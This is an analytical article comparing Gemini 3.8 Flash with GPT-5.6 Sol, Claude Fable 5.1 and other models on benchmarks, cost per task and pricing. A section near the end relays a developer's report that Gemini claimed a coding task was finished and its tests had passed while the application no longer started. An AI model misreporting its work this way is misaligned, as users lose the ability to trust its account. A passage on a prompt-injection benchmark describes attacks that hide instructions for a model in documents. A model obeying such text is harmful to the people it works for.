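| Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5 to 158.3 | 61 |

*Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, with scores from version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index.*

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank in the same order on both. Fable 5 and Sol were too close to rank with any confidence from Epoch's data. Gemini 3.7 Flash was about four points behind Sol, and their intervals barely overlap.

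Epoch estimates that the best models have been gaining 14 points a year, so four points is a little over three months of progress. Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August, also scored slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in March.

Gemini 3.8 Flash would have needed to gain those four points in three weeks to catch Sol on Epoch's scale. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored three points higher than 3.6 Flash on that scale and four points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained only three more points on the index, so it probably gained about two on Epoch's scale. That would put it close behind Sol, much as it was on the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5.1 improved on a model that was already ahead of Sol, so there is little reason to expect it to lose first place.

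But the two indexes differ sharply on Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis scored it level with Sol, while Epoch estimated it at five points below Sol and one point below Gemini 3.7 Flash. A model's rank among the leading models can depend heavily on which benchmarks an index averages.

### Which gap was larger than the noise?

Artificial Analysis's target precision implies a margin of error of about 1.4 points on the gap between two models. If the real margin were twice as large, which is possible with so many long agentic tasks, a two-point gap would fall within it. A seven-point gap would exceed even four times the implied margin.

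Some evidence suggests that small gaps on the index are more than grading noise. In July, Opus 5 scored 61, Fable 5 scored 60 and Sol scored 59. After the August regrading, all three scores were two points higher, so the one-point gaps remained. The gaps could still reflect luck in the models' answers, because the company may have regraded many of the same answers without running the models again.

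Sol at its highest setting was therefore probably slightly stronger than Gemini on these tests. The evidence doesn't support a broader claim, because Sol's lead disappeared at xhigh and Gemini was later ahead on legal work. Fable 5.1's lead over Gemini was as large as the difference between Gemini's low and high settings, which is more than noise could plausibly explain.

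## Why did it cost less per task, and would that last?

Gemini 3.8 Flash used about three times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, but each token cost less than a fifth as much. The average index task therefore cost $0.58 on Gemini and $0.95 on Sol. It cost $3.69 on Claude Fable 5.1. Google plans to double its prices on 1 January 2027. If usage stays the same, Gemini will then cost about $1.16 per task, more than Sol did in September.

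### How tokens become dollars

Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task from the tokens a model uses while taking the index tests. For each test, it multiplies the fresh input, cached input and output by their prices, adds up the results and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages the tests, using the same weights as for the index score:

Cost per task = 0.20 × cost of a GDPval-AA task + 0.16 × cost of a Terminal-Bench job + 0.14 × cost of a τ³-Banking case + …

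Half of the weight belongs to agentic tests, where the cost depends heavily on the number of turns. Suppose a model takes 50 turns to fix a bug, and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history of the job, half of them produced by the model. The software sends the whole history back every time. Over the job, the model takes in 1,275,000 tokens of input, of which only 50,000 are new. At Google's introductory rates, the job costs about 22 cents:

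| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 50,000 | $0.75 | 3.8 cents |
| Cached input | 1,225,000 | $0.075 | 9.2 cents |
| Output | 25,000 | $3.75 | 9.4 cents |

*An invented job, assuming that Google's cache supplies all the repeated text.*

Without the cached rate, the same job would cost about $1.05. A job with 100 turns would cost about 63 cents, nearly three times as much as one with 50, because doubling the number of turns quadruples the cached input.

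OpenAI and Anthropic also charge 25% more than the normal input rate for text they store in the cache. OpenAI introduced this surcharge with GPT-5.6, as Artificial Analysis noted in July.

Measured costs can change slightly from day to day. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task on 1 September and $3.69 a day later. This is probably because the company, according to its current methodology page, combines its token counts with live measurements of the share of input that each model's cache normally supplies. A small change in that share changes the cost even if nobody reruns the tests.

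### What made up each bill

Artificial Analysis also publishes the total cost of running the index once, without the repeat attempts. Multiplying each model's output by its list price gives a rough split of that bill:

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $0.58 | $0.95 | $3.69 |
| Bill for the full run | $825.83 | $2,017.29 | $8,523.16 |
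| Output tokens in the full run | 120 million | 70 million | 144 million |
| Estimated cost of output | $450 | $1,400 | $7,200 |
| Estimated cost of input | $375 | $615 | $1,300 |

*Early September 2026. The last two rows are calculated from list prices. Fable 5.1's output cost is slightly too high, because cheaper fallback models produced about 4% of the tokens.*

Gemini produced 50 million more output tokens than Sol, but its output cost about a third as much in total. Fable 5.1 produced only 20% more tokens than Gemini, so its much larger bill came almost entirely from its higher prices.

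Gemini used roughly 3.3 times as many tokens per task as Sol, judging by what each task cost. Sol's rates for fresh input, cached input and output were all 5.3 times Google's, so a task that cost $0.58 on Gemini would have cost about $3.09 on Sol with the same token usage. It actually cost $0.95 on Sol. OpenAI's cache surcharge makes the token estimate slightly too low.

Gemini averaged 48,000 output tokens per task, according to Artificial Analysis, while Sol averaged 15,000 in July. At September prices, that output comes to 18 cents per task for Gemini and 30 cents for Sol, because Gemini's price per token was much lower.

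Output therefore accounted for less than a third of Gemini's $0.58. The other 40 cents paid for input, which is enough for about 530,000 uncached tokens or 5.3 million cached ones. Developers may save more on a long agentic job with Gemini by shortening the history or reducing the number of turns than by asking for shorter answers.

### Why the full bills were further apart

Sol cost 2.4 times as much as Gemini in total, but only 1.6 times as much per task. Fable 5.1 cost 10.3 times as much as Gemini in total and 6.4 times as much per task. The ratios differ because the total is a simple sum of the dollars spent, while the cost per task depends on how the tests are weighted.

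For example, an index might give equal weight to a 1,000-question exam and a set of 100 agentic jobs.

| | Cost per question | Cost per job | Full bill | Weighted cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $0.05 | $1.00 | $150 | $0.53 |
| Model B | $0.20 | $1.50 | $350 | $0.85 |

Model B's bill is 2.3 times as large as Model A's, but its weighted cost per task is 1.6 times as high. The exam has so many questions that it dominates the bills. In the weighted average, it counts for no more than the agentic jobs, where the two models are closer in cost.

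The real index is even less balanced. Humanity's Last Exam has 24 times as many tasks as Terminal-Bench but a smaller weight, so an extra dollar spent on Terminal-Bench raises the cost per task 32 times as much as one spent on Humanity's Last Exam.

The weighting also makes the cost per task much higher than a plain average. Even without AA-Omniscience, the index has 3,220 tasks, so Gemini's bill of $825.83 comes to less than 26 cents per task. When Artificial Analysis introduced the measure in June, it described dividing the total cost by the number of tasks, which would have given the same ratios between models as the full bills. By August, the company was describing a weighted average.

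Gemini's cost advantage was larger on exam questions than on agentic work. Based on the full bills, it used 2.2 times as many tokens as Sol, compared with 3.3 times in the weighted figures. Most of that difference must come from the agentic tests, which have few tasks but large weights.

Agentic tasks use a lot of cached input, so Fable 5.1's low price for it also narrowed the cost gap with Gemini. Anthropic's recent cut to that price saved about $1.40 per task. Without the cut, Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 per task, nearly nine times as much as Gemini.

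### Why 3.8 Flash cost more than 3.7 Flash

Gemini 3.7 Flash cost $0.40 per task at the same token prices, so 3.8 Flash cost about 45% more per task. Artificial Analysis, which rounded the increase to 40%, attributed it to 3.8 Flash producing 30% more output tokens per task and taking more turns on the agentic tests.

The extra turns probably mattered more. Output rose 30% to 48,000 tokens per task, and the additional 11,000 or so tokens cost 4 cents at Google's introductory rate. The total cost rose by 18 cents, so the other 14 cents must have come from input, which cost about half as much again as before. If each turn added the same amount of text as before, about a quarter more turns would be enough to cause that increase, because the software sends back a longer history each time.

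The extra work was deliberate, as Google had said at launch, and customers could avoid much of it by choosing a lower effort level. At medium effort, 3.8 Flash cost $0.41 per task and scored 57, one point more than 3.7 Flash had scored at high effort for $0.40. The new model was therefore only slightly better at about the same cost, and the rest of its three-point gain came from doing more work.

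Gemini 3.7 Flash produced 64 million output tokens over the full run and 3.8 Flash produced 120 million, an increase of 88%. This is much larger than the 30% increase, but both figures can be right because the 30% is a weighted average and the 88% compares unweighted totals.

Unless output fell on some of the other tests, the agentic tests can explain at most about 12 million of the 56 million extra tokens. GDPval-AA, the agentic test with the most tasks, has a weight of 20%. If the whole weighted increase of 11,000 tokens had come from that test, the model would have produced 55,000 more tokens on each of its 220 tasks, or about 12 million in total. The same weighted increase on Terminal-Bench or τ³-Banking would account for even fewer tokens.

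At least 44 million must have come from the exam-style and coding questions. These questions have little effect on the cost per task, and Artificial Analysis did not name any of them as a main source of the higher score. Much of the extra reasoning therefore seems to have brought little improvement.

3.7 Flash already used more tokens per task than 3.6 Flash, but Google's introductory discount hid the effect on cost. Artificial Analysis reported in August that 3.7 Flash cost 30% less per task than 3.6 Flash, which implies about $0.57 per task for the older model. Google had halved the price of each token, so a 30% saving means that token usage had risen by about 40%. At the standard price, an average task would have cost roughly $0.57 on 3.6 Flash, $0.80 on 3.7 Flash and $1.16 on 3.8 Flash, roughly doubling in six weeks.

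Anthropic's Fable 5.1 similarly cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, despite cheaper cached input, because it used about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

### What changes on 1 January 2027

Google will charge $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens after the introductory price ends on 31 December, according to a footnote in its launch post that the technology site tbreak reported. Google published the same rates and dates for 3.7 Flash in August, and Google Cloud also applied them to 3.6 Flash, so customers cannot avoid the increase by moving back to either model.

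Cached input keeps its 90% discount, so its price will double too, to $0.15. With every rate doubling, the cost of a task doubles exactly if the model uses the same tokens:

| Model and effort level | Index score | Cost per task, September 2026 | Cost per task at standard prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 52 | $0.24 | $0.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 57 | $0.41 | $0.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 59 | $0.58 | $1.16 |
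| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 61 | $0.95 | $1.19 to $1.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 66 | $3.69 | $3.69 |

*Scores and September costs are from index version 4.1.1. The last column assumes unchanged token use. Sol's standard price is the one OpenAI charged before its August promotion.*

Google plans to double its rates. If Sol's price stayed at its September level, Gemini at high effort would then cost 22% more per task than Sol and score two points lower. Gemini would stay cheaper only if Google raised its rates by less than about 64%.

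Sol also looks cheaper for the same score when Gemini is billed at Google's standard price. In September, Sol at xhigh effort matched Gemini's score of 59. Artificial Analysis called Gemini the cheapest model at that score, so Sol must have cost more than Gemini's $0.58 per task, but it almost certainly cost less than the $0.95 it cost at max effort.

On the full bill, though, Gemini would still be cheaper at the standard price, at about $1,652, or 18% less than Sol. Sol's rates would then be 2.7 times Google's, so Gemini would be cheaper on any work where it used less than 2.7 times as many tokens as Sol. It used 2.2 times as many over the full run, but 3.3 times as many in the weighted average. After the increase, Gemini is likely to remain cheaper for short questions and to lose its cost advantage on long agentic jobs.

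### Sol's price was temporary too

Sol's $0.95 also depended on a discount, which OpenAI had guaranteed only until 21 November. At the original rates of $5 for input and $30 for output, Sol's input would cost 25% more and its output 50% more, so a task would cost between $1.19 and $1.43. If Sol still produced about 15,000 output tokens per task, as it did in July, it would cost about $1.26 per task. If both discounts ended, Gemini would again be slightly cheaper than Sol, at $1.16.

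Sol's July cost of $1.04 is unsuitable for this comparison, even though OpenAI was charging its original rates at the time. Artificial Analysis changed its cost method on 30 July, which it said raised the estimates slightly. A week later, version 4.1.1 introduced a new edition of the banking test.

The cost of GPT-5.6 Terra shows roughly how much these changes mattered. *Sol now costs over 20% less* shows that OpenAI cut all of Terra's rates by 20% on 30 July. That should have lowered its cost per task from $0.55 to $0.44, but in September it was $0.53, so something other than price had raised the measured cost by about 20%. Adding 20% to Sol's $1.04 gives $1.25, very close to the estimate based on its output tokens.

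### Has Google changed its plans?

Google was still charging the introductory price two months after the launch. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemini 3.8 Flash (Medium)*, a page from 2 November, lists the model at $0.75 and $3.75. Google could still extend the offer before the end of December, but its published plan was to double the price.

Google used the same approach for its next flagship. *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* lists that model at $2 and $10 until 30 November, and at $4 and $20 afterwards. Anthropic instead lowered its prices for the successor to Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40, with cached input at $0.20, all 20% below the rates for Fable 5.1.

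The $0.58 figure doesn't apply to later versions of the index. On the November page, Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort cost $6.26 per task, 15 times the $0.41 measured in September, although Google's price per token hadn't changed. Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests with longer and harder ones.

The increase had begun earlier. Artificial Analysis found that, on version 4.3.2, Gemini cost $0.93 per task at medium effort and Sol cost $0.26 at low effort. A customer could therefore already spend less per task by using Sol at a lower effort level, before any increase in Google's prices. Because the effort levels differ, the figures do not show that Sol was cheaper for work of the same quality.

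## Did it approach flagship performance, as Google said?

Gemini 3.8 Flash outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of the 14 tests in Google's launch table, though four of those leads were a point or less. It also came close to Claude Fable 5.1 on some coding and legal tests. But both flagships were far ahead on broad office work and the hardest agentic tasks.

### What Google claimed

Google described the model as "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models". That wording commits Google to very little. Google named no rival, and "higher-cost" could include mid-range models such as Claude Sonnet 5, which also cost more than Gemini. "Often" could mean most of the time or much less, and one model can approach another while staying well behind it.

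Google's claim holds up if Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within a few points of Sol and Fable 5.1 on a good share of tests, including some that Google neither ran nor chose. Large gaps on difficult tests count against it. Ties on easier tests are weak evidence, because all the strongest models score near the top on them.

Google also made two narrower claims. It said that 3.8 Flash beat "most larger frontier models" on the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1 at a fraction of the cost, and that it outperformed other frontier models on a finance benchmark and a legal one. Both claims were still on Google DeepMind's product page in late November.

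### The launch table

Google published its results as an image. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026), a page from the maker of an AI web browser, transcribes them line by line. The table compares Gemini 3.8 Flash with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and its own predecessor.

| Test | Type of work | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
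|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 73.7% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 89.4% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | General agentic tasks | 19.1% | 37.3% | 51.8% |
| OSWorld-2.0 | Operating a computer | 59.0% | 62.6% | 75.4% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work | 1,545 Elo | 1,710 Elo | 1,824 Elo |
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 61.4% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
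| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 10.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GDP.pdf | Understanding expert documents | 35.0% | 40.0% | 37.0% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Reading complex charts | 86.2% | 85.8% | 83.7% |
| LVBench | Understanding long videos | 87.1% | 82.1% | 75.4% |
| HLE-Verified | Hard academic questions | 54.9% | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| BioMysteryBench, solvable by humans | Analysing biological data | 88.8% | 79.5% | 90.1% |
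| BioMysteryBench, difficult for humans | Analysing biological data | 56.5% | 44.7% | 49.4% |
| LABBench2 | Biology research | 86.2% | 82.1% | 84.2% |

*Google's figures of 2 September 2026. On LVBench, Gemini scored 87.8% in a second mode that lets it choose which parts of a video to watch.*

Gemini had the best score in 8 of the 14 rows, the same count as in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026). Opus 5 had the best score in five of the other rows, and Sol in one.

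Fable 5.1 is missing from the table. Anthropic had released it only the day before, but Google could have used Claude Fable 5, which had been out since at least June and which Google included in a separate chart about security. Opus 5 was still a strong comparison, since it scored one point higher than Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index.

Google's table doesn't state effort levels, which makes it harder to judge whether the comparison was fair. But Shao reported that the DeepSWE scores came from Gemini at high effort and Opus 5 at max, the top setting for each.

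Several of the numbers come from other organisations. The finance and legal scores match those of the testing company Vals AI, and GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's benchmark. OpenAI published Sol's 72.7% on DeepSWE in July, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. But Google is the only source for Gemini's score on HLE-Verified, as Laurent (2026) pointed out in *Gemini 3.8 Flash: Accuracy, Latency, and Cost for Research Tasks*.

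Google had mixed its sources this way before. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, links to the Vals AI and Artificial Analysis leaderboards but says Google itself calculated Gemini's results on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Coding: level on DeepSWE

DeepSWE tests whether a model can turn a short request into a working change to existing software. It has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. The company Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

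The model works alone, without internet access. A hand-written program then checks whether the changed software behaves correctly, and any working solution passes. Each model attempts every task four times, which makes 452 attempts. Running out of time counts as a failure, but attempts that fail because of a fault in the provider's service don't count.

Version 1.1, from June, uses the same tasks as the first version, but Datacurve began testing each model's saved code in a clean environment and removed some unreliable checks. Its announcement, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), reported that pass rates and model rankings changed little.

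Gemini's one-point lead over Sol on this test is about five attempts out of 452. Even if every attempt were independent, chance could move each score by about four points in either direction, so Gemini, Sol and Opus 5 were level. Google's statement that its model beat most larger ones is accurate for the models in the table, but the data can't show which of Gemini and Sol is better.

The evidence for the cost claim is stronger. Shao reported that Gemini averaged $2.36 per task and Opus 5 averaged $11.84, even though Gemini used more output tokens and took more steps. At Google's standard price, Gemini's cost would double to $4.72, still about 40% of Opus 5's.

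Gemini's score rose slightly after launch, from 73.7% in Google's table. Datacurve's own leaderboard had it at 73.8% on 22 September, according to LLM Reference. One more pass would have raised the score by more than that. Dropping one failed attempt from the count because of a service fault could explain the change, since 333 passes are 73.7% of 452 attempts and 73.8% of 451.

The best available guide to Fable 5.1's performance on this test is the score of its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic measured at 74.3% in November, half a point above Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic ran the test itself and averaged five trials, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But unless Fable 5.1 was clearly better than its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Fable 5.1 on this kind of coding.

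### Coding: two versions of Terminal-Bench

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google's table shows Gemini 0.6 points ahead of Sol and 0.3 ahead of Opus 5. Each lead amounts to less than one of the test's 89 tasks.

Scores on this benchmark also depend heavily on who runs it and how. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the model 90.8% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.6%, an improvement of 9.2 points. Google's launch table gives them 89.4% and 85.8%, an improvement of 3.6 points. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that the tests used different harnesses, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results.

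Vals AI ran the same benchmark independently and got lower scores. Gemini reached 81.3%, according to Laurent, who took the figure from the benchmark tracker BenchLM. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 85.02% at max effort. Fable 5.1 needed a fallback model on 23 of its 267 attempts, and counting those as failures lowers its score to 79.03%.

| Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Attempts passed, out of 267 | Score |
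|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, with fallback | 227 | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 217 | 81.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, fallback counted as failure | 211 | 79.0% |

*The numbers of passes are calculated from the published scores, assuming that Gemini also made 267 attempts.*

Fable 5.1 led Gemini with fallback by a margin that could be due to chance, and it trailed Gemini without fallback. So this test supports Google's claim even when an outside tester runs it and compares Gemini with Fable 5.1.

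By contrast, Gemini scored far below Sol and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Google describes as a test of general agent capabilities. Gemini scored 19.1% and Sol scored 37.3%. TechSpot reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% in Anthropic's own run.

Gemini scored slightly higher than Sol on the older version of the benchmark but 18 points lower on the newer one. The older version has become too easy to show the differences between these models.

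Gemini also did worse on SWE-bench, an older test in which models fix real problems reported in public software projects. According to Laurent, it scored 80.0% in Vals AI's run, while Opus 5 led with 97.0%. Some models may have seen the original fixes in training, since they are public, so DeepSWE is probably the better guide to new work. But a 17-point gap is too large to ignore, and it shows how much Google's coding claim depends on the choice of DeepSWE.

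### Office work, finance and law

Gemini did poorly on GDPval-AA, the broadest test of professional work in the table. Its rating of 1,545 was 165 points below Sol's and 308 below the 1,853 that Artificial Analysis had measured for Fable 5.1 a day earlier. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps mean judges would prefer Sol's work to Gemini's about 72% of the time and Fable 5.1's about 85% of the time.

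Gemini was much stronger in finance. Vals AI's Finance Agent v2 tests models on the kind of questions a junior analyst answers from company filings, such as comparing how quickly two retailers sell their inventory. The model has two hours per question and can use tools to search filings, look up share prices and do calculations. The published scores come from 450 questions that Vals AI keeps private.

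Each question has a list of checks, some of them essential. An answer that fails an essential check scores zero, while one that misses a minor point gets partial credit. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) shows an answer about the health insurer Centene that scored 60%. It missed the two checks for stating that the company owed no rebate in 2020 or 2025.

Gemini averaged 61.44% with partial credit, the best of 58 systems, according to Tabbit's *Vals AI Finance Agent v2* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 60.60%, and Sol scored 53.8%. Vals AI had tested Fable 5.1 four days before this ranking, so Fable 5.1 was very probably among the 58 and scored lower than Gemini.

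Google's claim about finance therefore holds. Gemini 3.5 Flash already led the same benchmark in June, with 57.86% to Fable 5's 56.31%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash answered only 49.69% of the questions fully correctly, which ranked second on that stricter measure, so an analyst would still have to check its work.

The legal result supports Google's claim less well than the launch table suggests. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, designed a benchmark in which the model has to produce finished legal work from documents, spreadsheets and presentations, without using the internet. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, check the work against a list of criteria, and a task counts as passed only if the work meets every one.

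Tabbit's *Vals AI Harvey* (2026) reports that Gemini met 90.19% of the individual criteria but completed 10% of the tasks. A gap that wide is normal when one missed criterion fails the whole task. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would complete about one in ten tasks with 22 criteria each.

| Model | Tasks completed, out of 120 | Share |
|---|---|---|
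| Muse Spark 1.2 | 30.5 | 25.42% |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10.83% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 10.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 6.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 2.5% |

*Harvey's benchmark as run by Vals AI, early September 2026. The numbers of tasks are calculated from the shares. Half a task means that only one of the two judges passed it.*

Gemini's lead over Sol is probably real, but its lead over the two Anthropic models is only four tasks, which could be luck. Gemini ranked 11th of 59 systems. Muse Spark 1.2 completed two and a half times as many tasks as Gemini, although it scored two points lower on the index. Google's claim to have outperformed "other frontier models" is true of the four rivals in its table but not of the field as a whole.

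Gemini trailed on the last two tests of office skills. On GDP.pdf, a set of questions about documents written for experts where only fully correct answers get credit, it scored 35.0% to Sol's 40.0%. On OSWorld-2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, it was 3.6 points behind Sol and more than 16 points behind Opus 5.

### Science, charts and video

HLE-Verified is a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests in the index. Gemini scored 54.9%, effectively tied with Sol and Opus 5, which were half a point or less behind.

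Google Cloud reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 45.4% on the original exam, slightly below the 45.7% for 3.7 Flash, so there was little if any progress on academic questions since August. Artificial Analysis reports 59.1% for Fable 5.1 on the same exam. The two testers may have used different settings, but given the 14-point gap, Gemini is unlikely to have been close to Fable 5.1 here.

Gemini's best results against Sol came in biology. BioMysteryBench tests models on research problems in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Gemini beat Sol by more than nine points on the problems that human experts can solve and by almost 12 on those they find difficult.

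The second group may be very small. In Google's table, all six models' scores on it are multiples of 1/85, which would fit 17 problems attempted five times each. If so, Gemini's lead over Sol is about two problems, and its seven-point lead over Opus 5 is little more than one. The other group, where Gemini trailed Opus 5 by 1.3 points, may be a better guide to how the two models compare.

On LABBench2, a set of tasks from real biology research, Gemini scored 86.2%, four points more than Sol and two more than Opus 5.

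None of these biology scores covers Fable 5.1, whose safeguards rule out certain biology tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Gemini also has safeguards against biological misuse, and Google's scores don't show how often those safeguards interfere with legitimate research.

Gemini was also strong with images and video. It tied with Sol on scientific charts and led by five points on long videos. A new mode for deciding which parts of a video to watch raised its video score by only another 0.7 points.

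### Other outside tests

Google Cloud reported a lower score for Gemini on τ³-Banking, the customer-service test, than Artificial Analysis did (38.1% versus 45%). Artificial Analysis used a newer edition of the test with a corrected grader, which may explain the difference.

Vals AI also ran two older knowledge tests, and Laurent lists the results. Gemini scored 94.4% on GPQA Diamond, about one point below the best result. It scored 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, where Fable 5.1 led with 92.4%. These small gaps support Google's claim only weakly, because both tests are now easy for the best models.

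Gemini ranked lower when people compared its work with that of other models. On 3 September, according to Tabbit, it was 7th for text, 14th for agentic work and 18th for building web pages on Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. But it came fourth on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, with a score of 82.4%, which was below the human baseline.

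Gemini 3.8 Flash was far ahead of Sol in resisting prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that the model will obey them. On a benchmark of these attacks run by the security company Gray Swan, the success rates were 5.5% against Gemini, 6.5% against Fable 5 and 27.0% against Sol, according to figures Zeeb lists from Google's launch chart. This resistance matters most for agents that read email or browse the web unsupervised.

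### A developer's complaint

Benchmarks measure whether the finished work is correct, but they are little help in judging whether the model reports its own failures honestly. A developer who used Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described this problem in *Gemini 3.5 -3.8 flash review on real ML and DS jobs*, a post on Google's developer forum.

The developer had Gemini add a feature to an existing project and then had a different coding model review the result. Gemini had reported that the task was complete and the tests had passed, but the application no longer started and an unrelated feature had stopped working. After fixing these faults, Gemini reported success again. The reviewer then ran the full set of tests, of which Gemini had run only some, and found that the new code had broken other parts of the application.

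The developer had expected bugs, and the reviewer thought the code itself could be good. The complaint was that nobody could rely on the model's account of its work. Laurent quotes Google's developer documentation as saying that the model "verifies its work along the way". No reply from Google appears with the post.

This is one developer's experience with one project. The developer did not give the same job to Sol or Fable 5.1, either of which might have made similar mistakes. Antigravity, which gives the model its tools and records the task's progress, may also have contributed to the mistakes.

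Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.7% on DeepSWE, so more than a quarter of its attempts failed. The benchmark caught those failures with checks that the model did not write. A customer without good tests of their own could accept similar failures as finished work.

### Where it led, came close or trailed

| Test | Against GPT-5.6 Sol | Against Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | Ahead | Probably ahead |
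| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Ahead | Close |
| BioMysteryBench and LABBench2 | Ahead | Unknown |
| LVBench | Ahead | Unknown |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Level | Probably level |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Level | Close |
| HLE-Verified | Level | Probably behind |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Level | Unknown |
| GDP.pdf and OSWorld-2.0 | Slightly behind | Unknown |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Well behind | Far behind |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Far behind | Far behind |

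*"Level" means a gap of one point or less. The judgements about Fable 5.1 marked "probably" rest on related models or tests.*

Google's claim is fair if the "higher-cost frontier model" is Sol. Gemini matched or beat Sol on most of the tests, and Vals AI's independent finance and legal results support this. However, Google chose which tests to publish, and Gemini was two points behind Sol on the broader Artificial Analysis index.

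The claim is much weaker for Fable 5.1. Gemini came close on coding tests with clear goals and on specialised work with a defined set of documents. But it was far behind on GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0, the two tests that cover the widest range of work, and customers buy a flagship largely to get a model that can handle that range.

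## When was the cheaper model the better choice?

Of the three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best value for work where failures cost little to catch and redo, or where the other two were no more accurate. But by the end of its launch day, other companies were selling models that matched or beat its index scores for less money, so a model outside these three was often the best choice.

### The Pareto frontier on launch day

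Judged on score and cost alone, a model is a poor buy if another model scores at least as high for less money, or higher for the same money. Models with no such alternative are on the Pareto frontier.

Artificial Analysis announced on 2 September that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort was on this frontier. It scored 59 and cost $0.58 per task. The next cheapest models that scored at least 59 were Sol at xhigh effort ($0.63) and Z AI's GLM-5.3 ($0.68).

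Gemini lost its place the same day, when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. That model scored 61 at $0.55 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

| Model and effort level | Index score | Cost per task | Cheaper model with at least the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash (max) | 57 | $0.09 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 52 | $0.24 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 57 | $0.41 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
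| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 57 | $0.53 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | 61 | $0.55 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 59 | $0.58 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 59 | $0.63 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 60 | $0.68 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| Grok 4.6 (high) | 61 | $0.94 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 61 | $0.95 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 63 | $2.34 | None |
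| Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | 65 | $2.72 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 66 | $3.69 | None |

*Index version 4.1.1, early September 2026. The last column considers only the models in the table.*

Fable 5.1 was therefore the only one of the three models still on the frontier. No other model scored as high, so it would have been on the frontier at any price.

Muse Spark cost only three cents less per task than Gemini, a difference of about 5%. Measured costs can change by more than that. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Grok 4.6 at $0.84 per task on 12 August, 10 cents less than its September figure. Muse Spark had a clearer advantage on office work, with a GDPval-AA rating of 1,709 against Gemini's 1,545.

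### The cheaper rivals

Gemini was hardest to justify when compared with GLM-5.3 Flash, which scored 57 at $0.09 per task, less than a sixth of what Gemini cost at high effort, according to Qubrid's *GLM-5.3-Flash benchmarks*. Z AI charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. It also publishes the model's weights, so other companies can run the model and sell access.

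On τ³-Banking, the customer-service test, GLM-5.3 Flash and Fable 5.1 at max effort both scored 47%, and Gemini scored 45%. On this evidence, a bank would have had no reason to pay more for Fable or Gemini for this kind of work.

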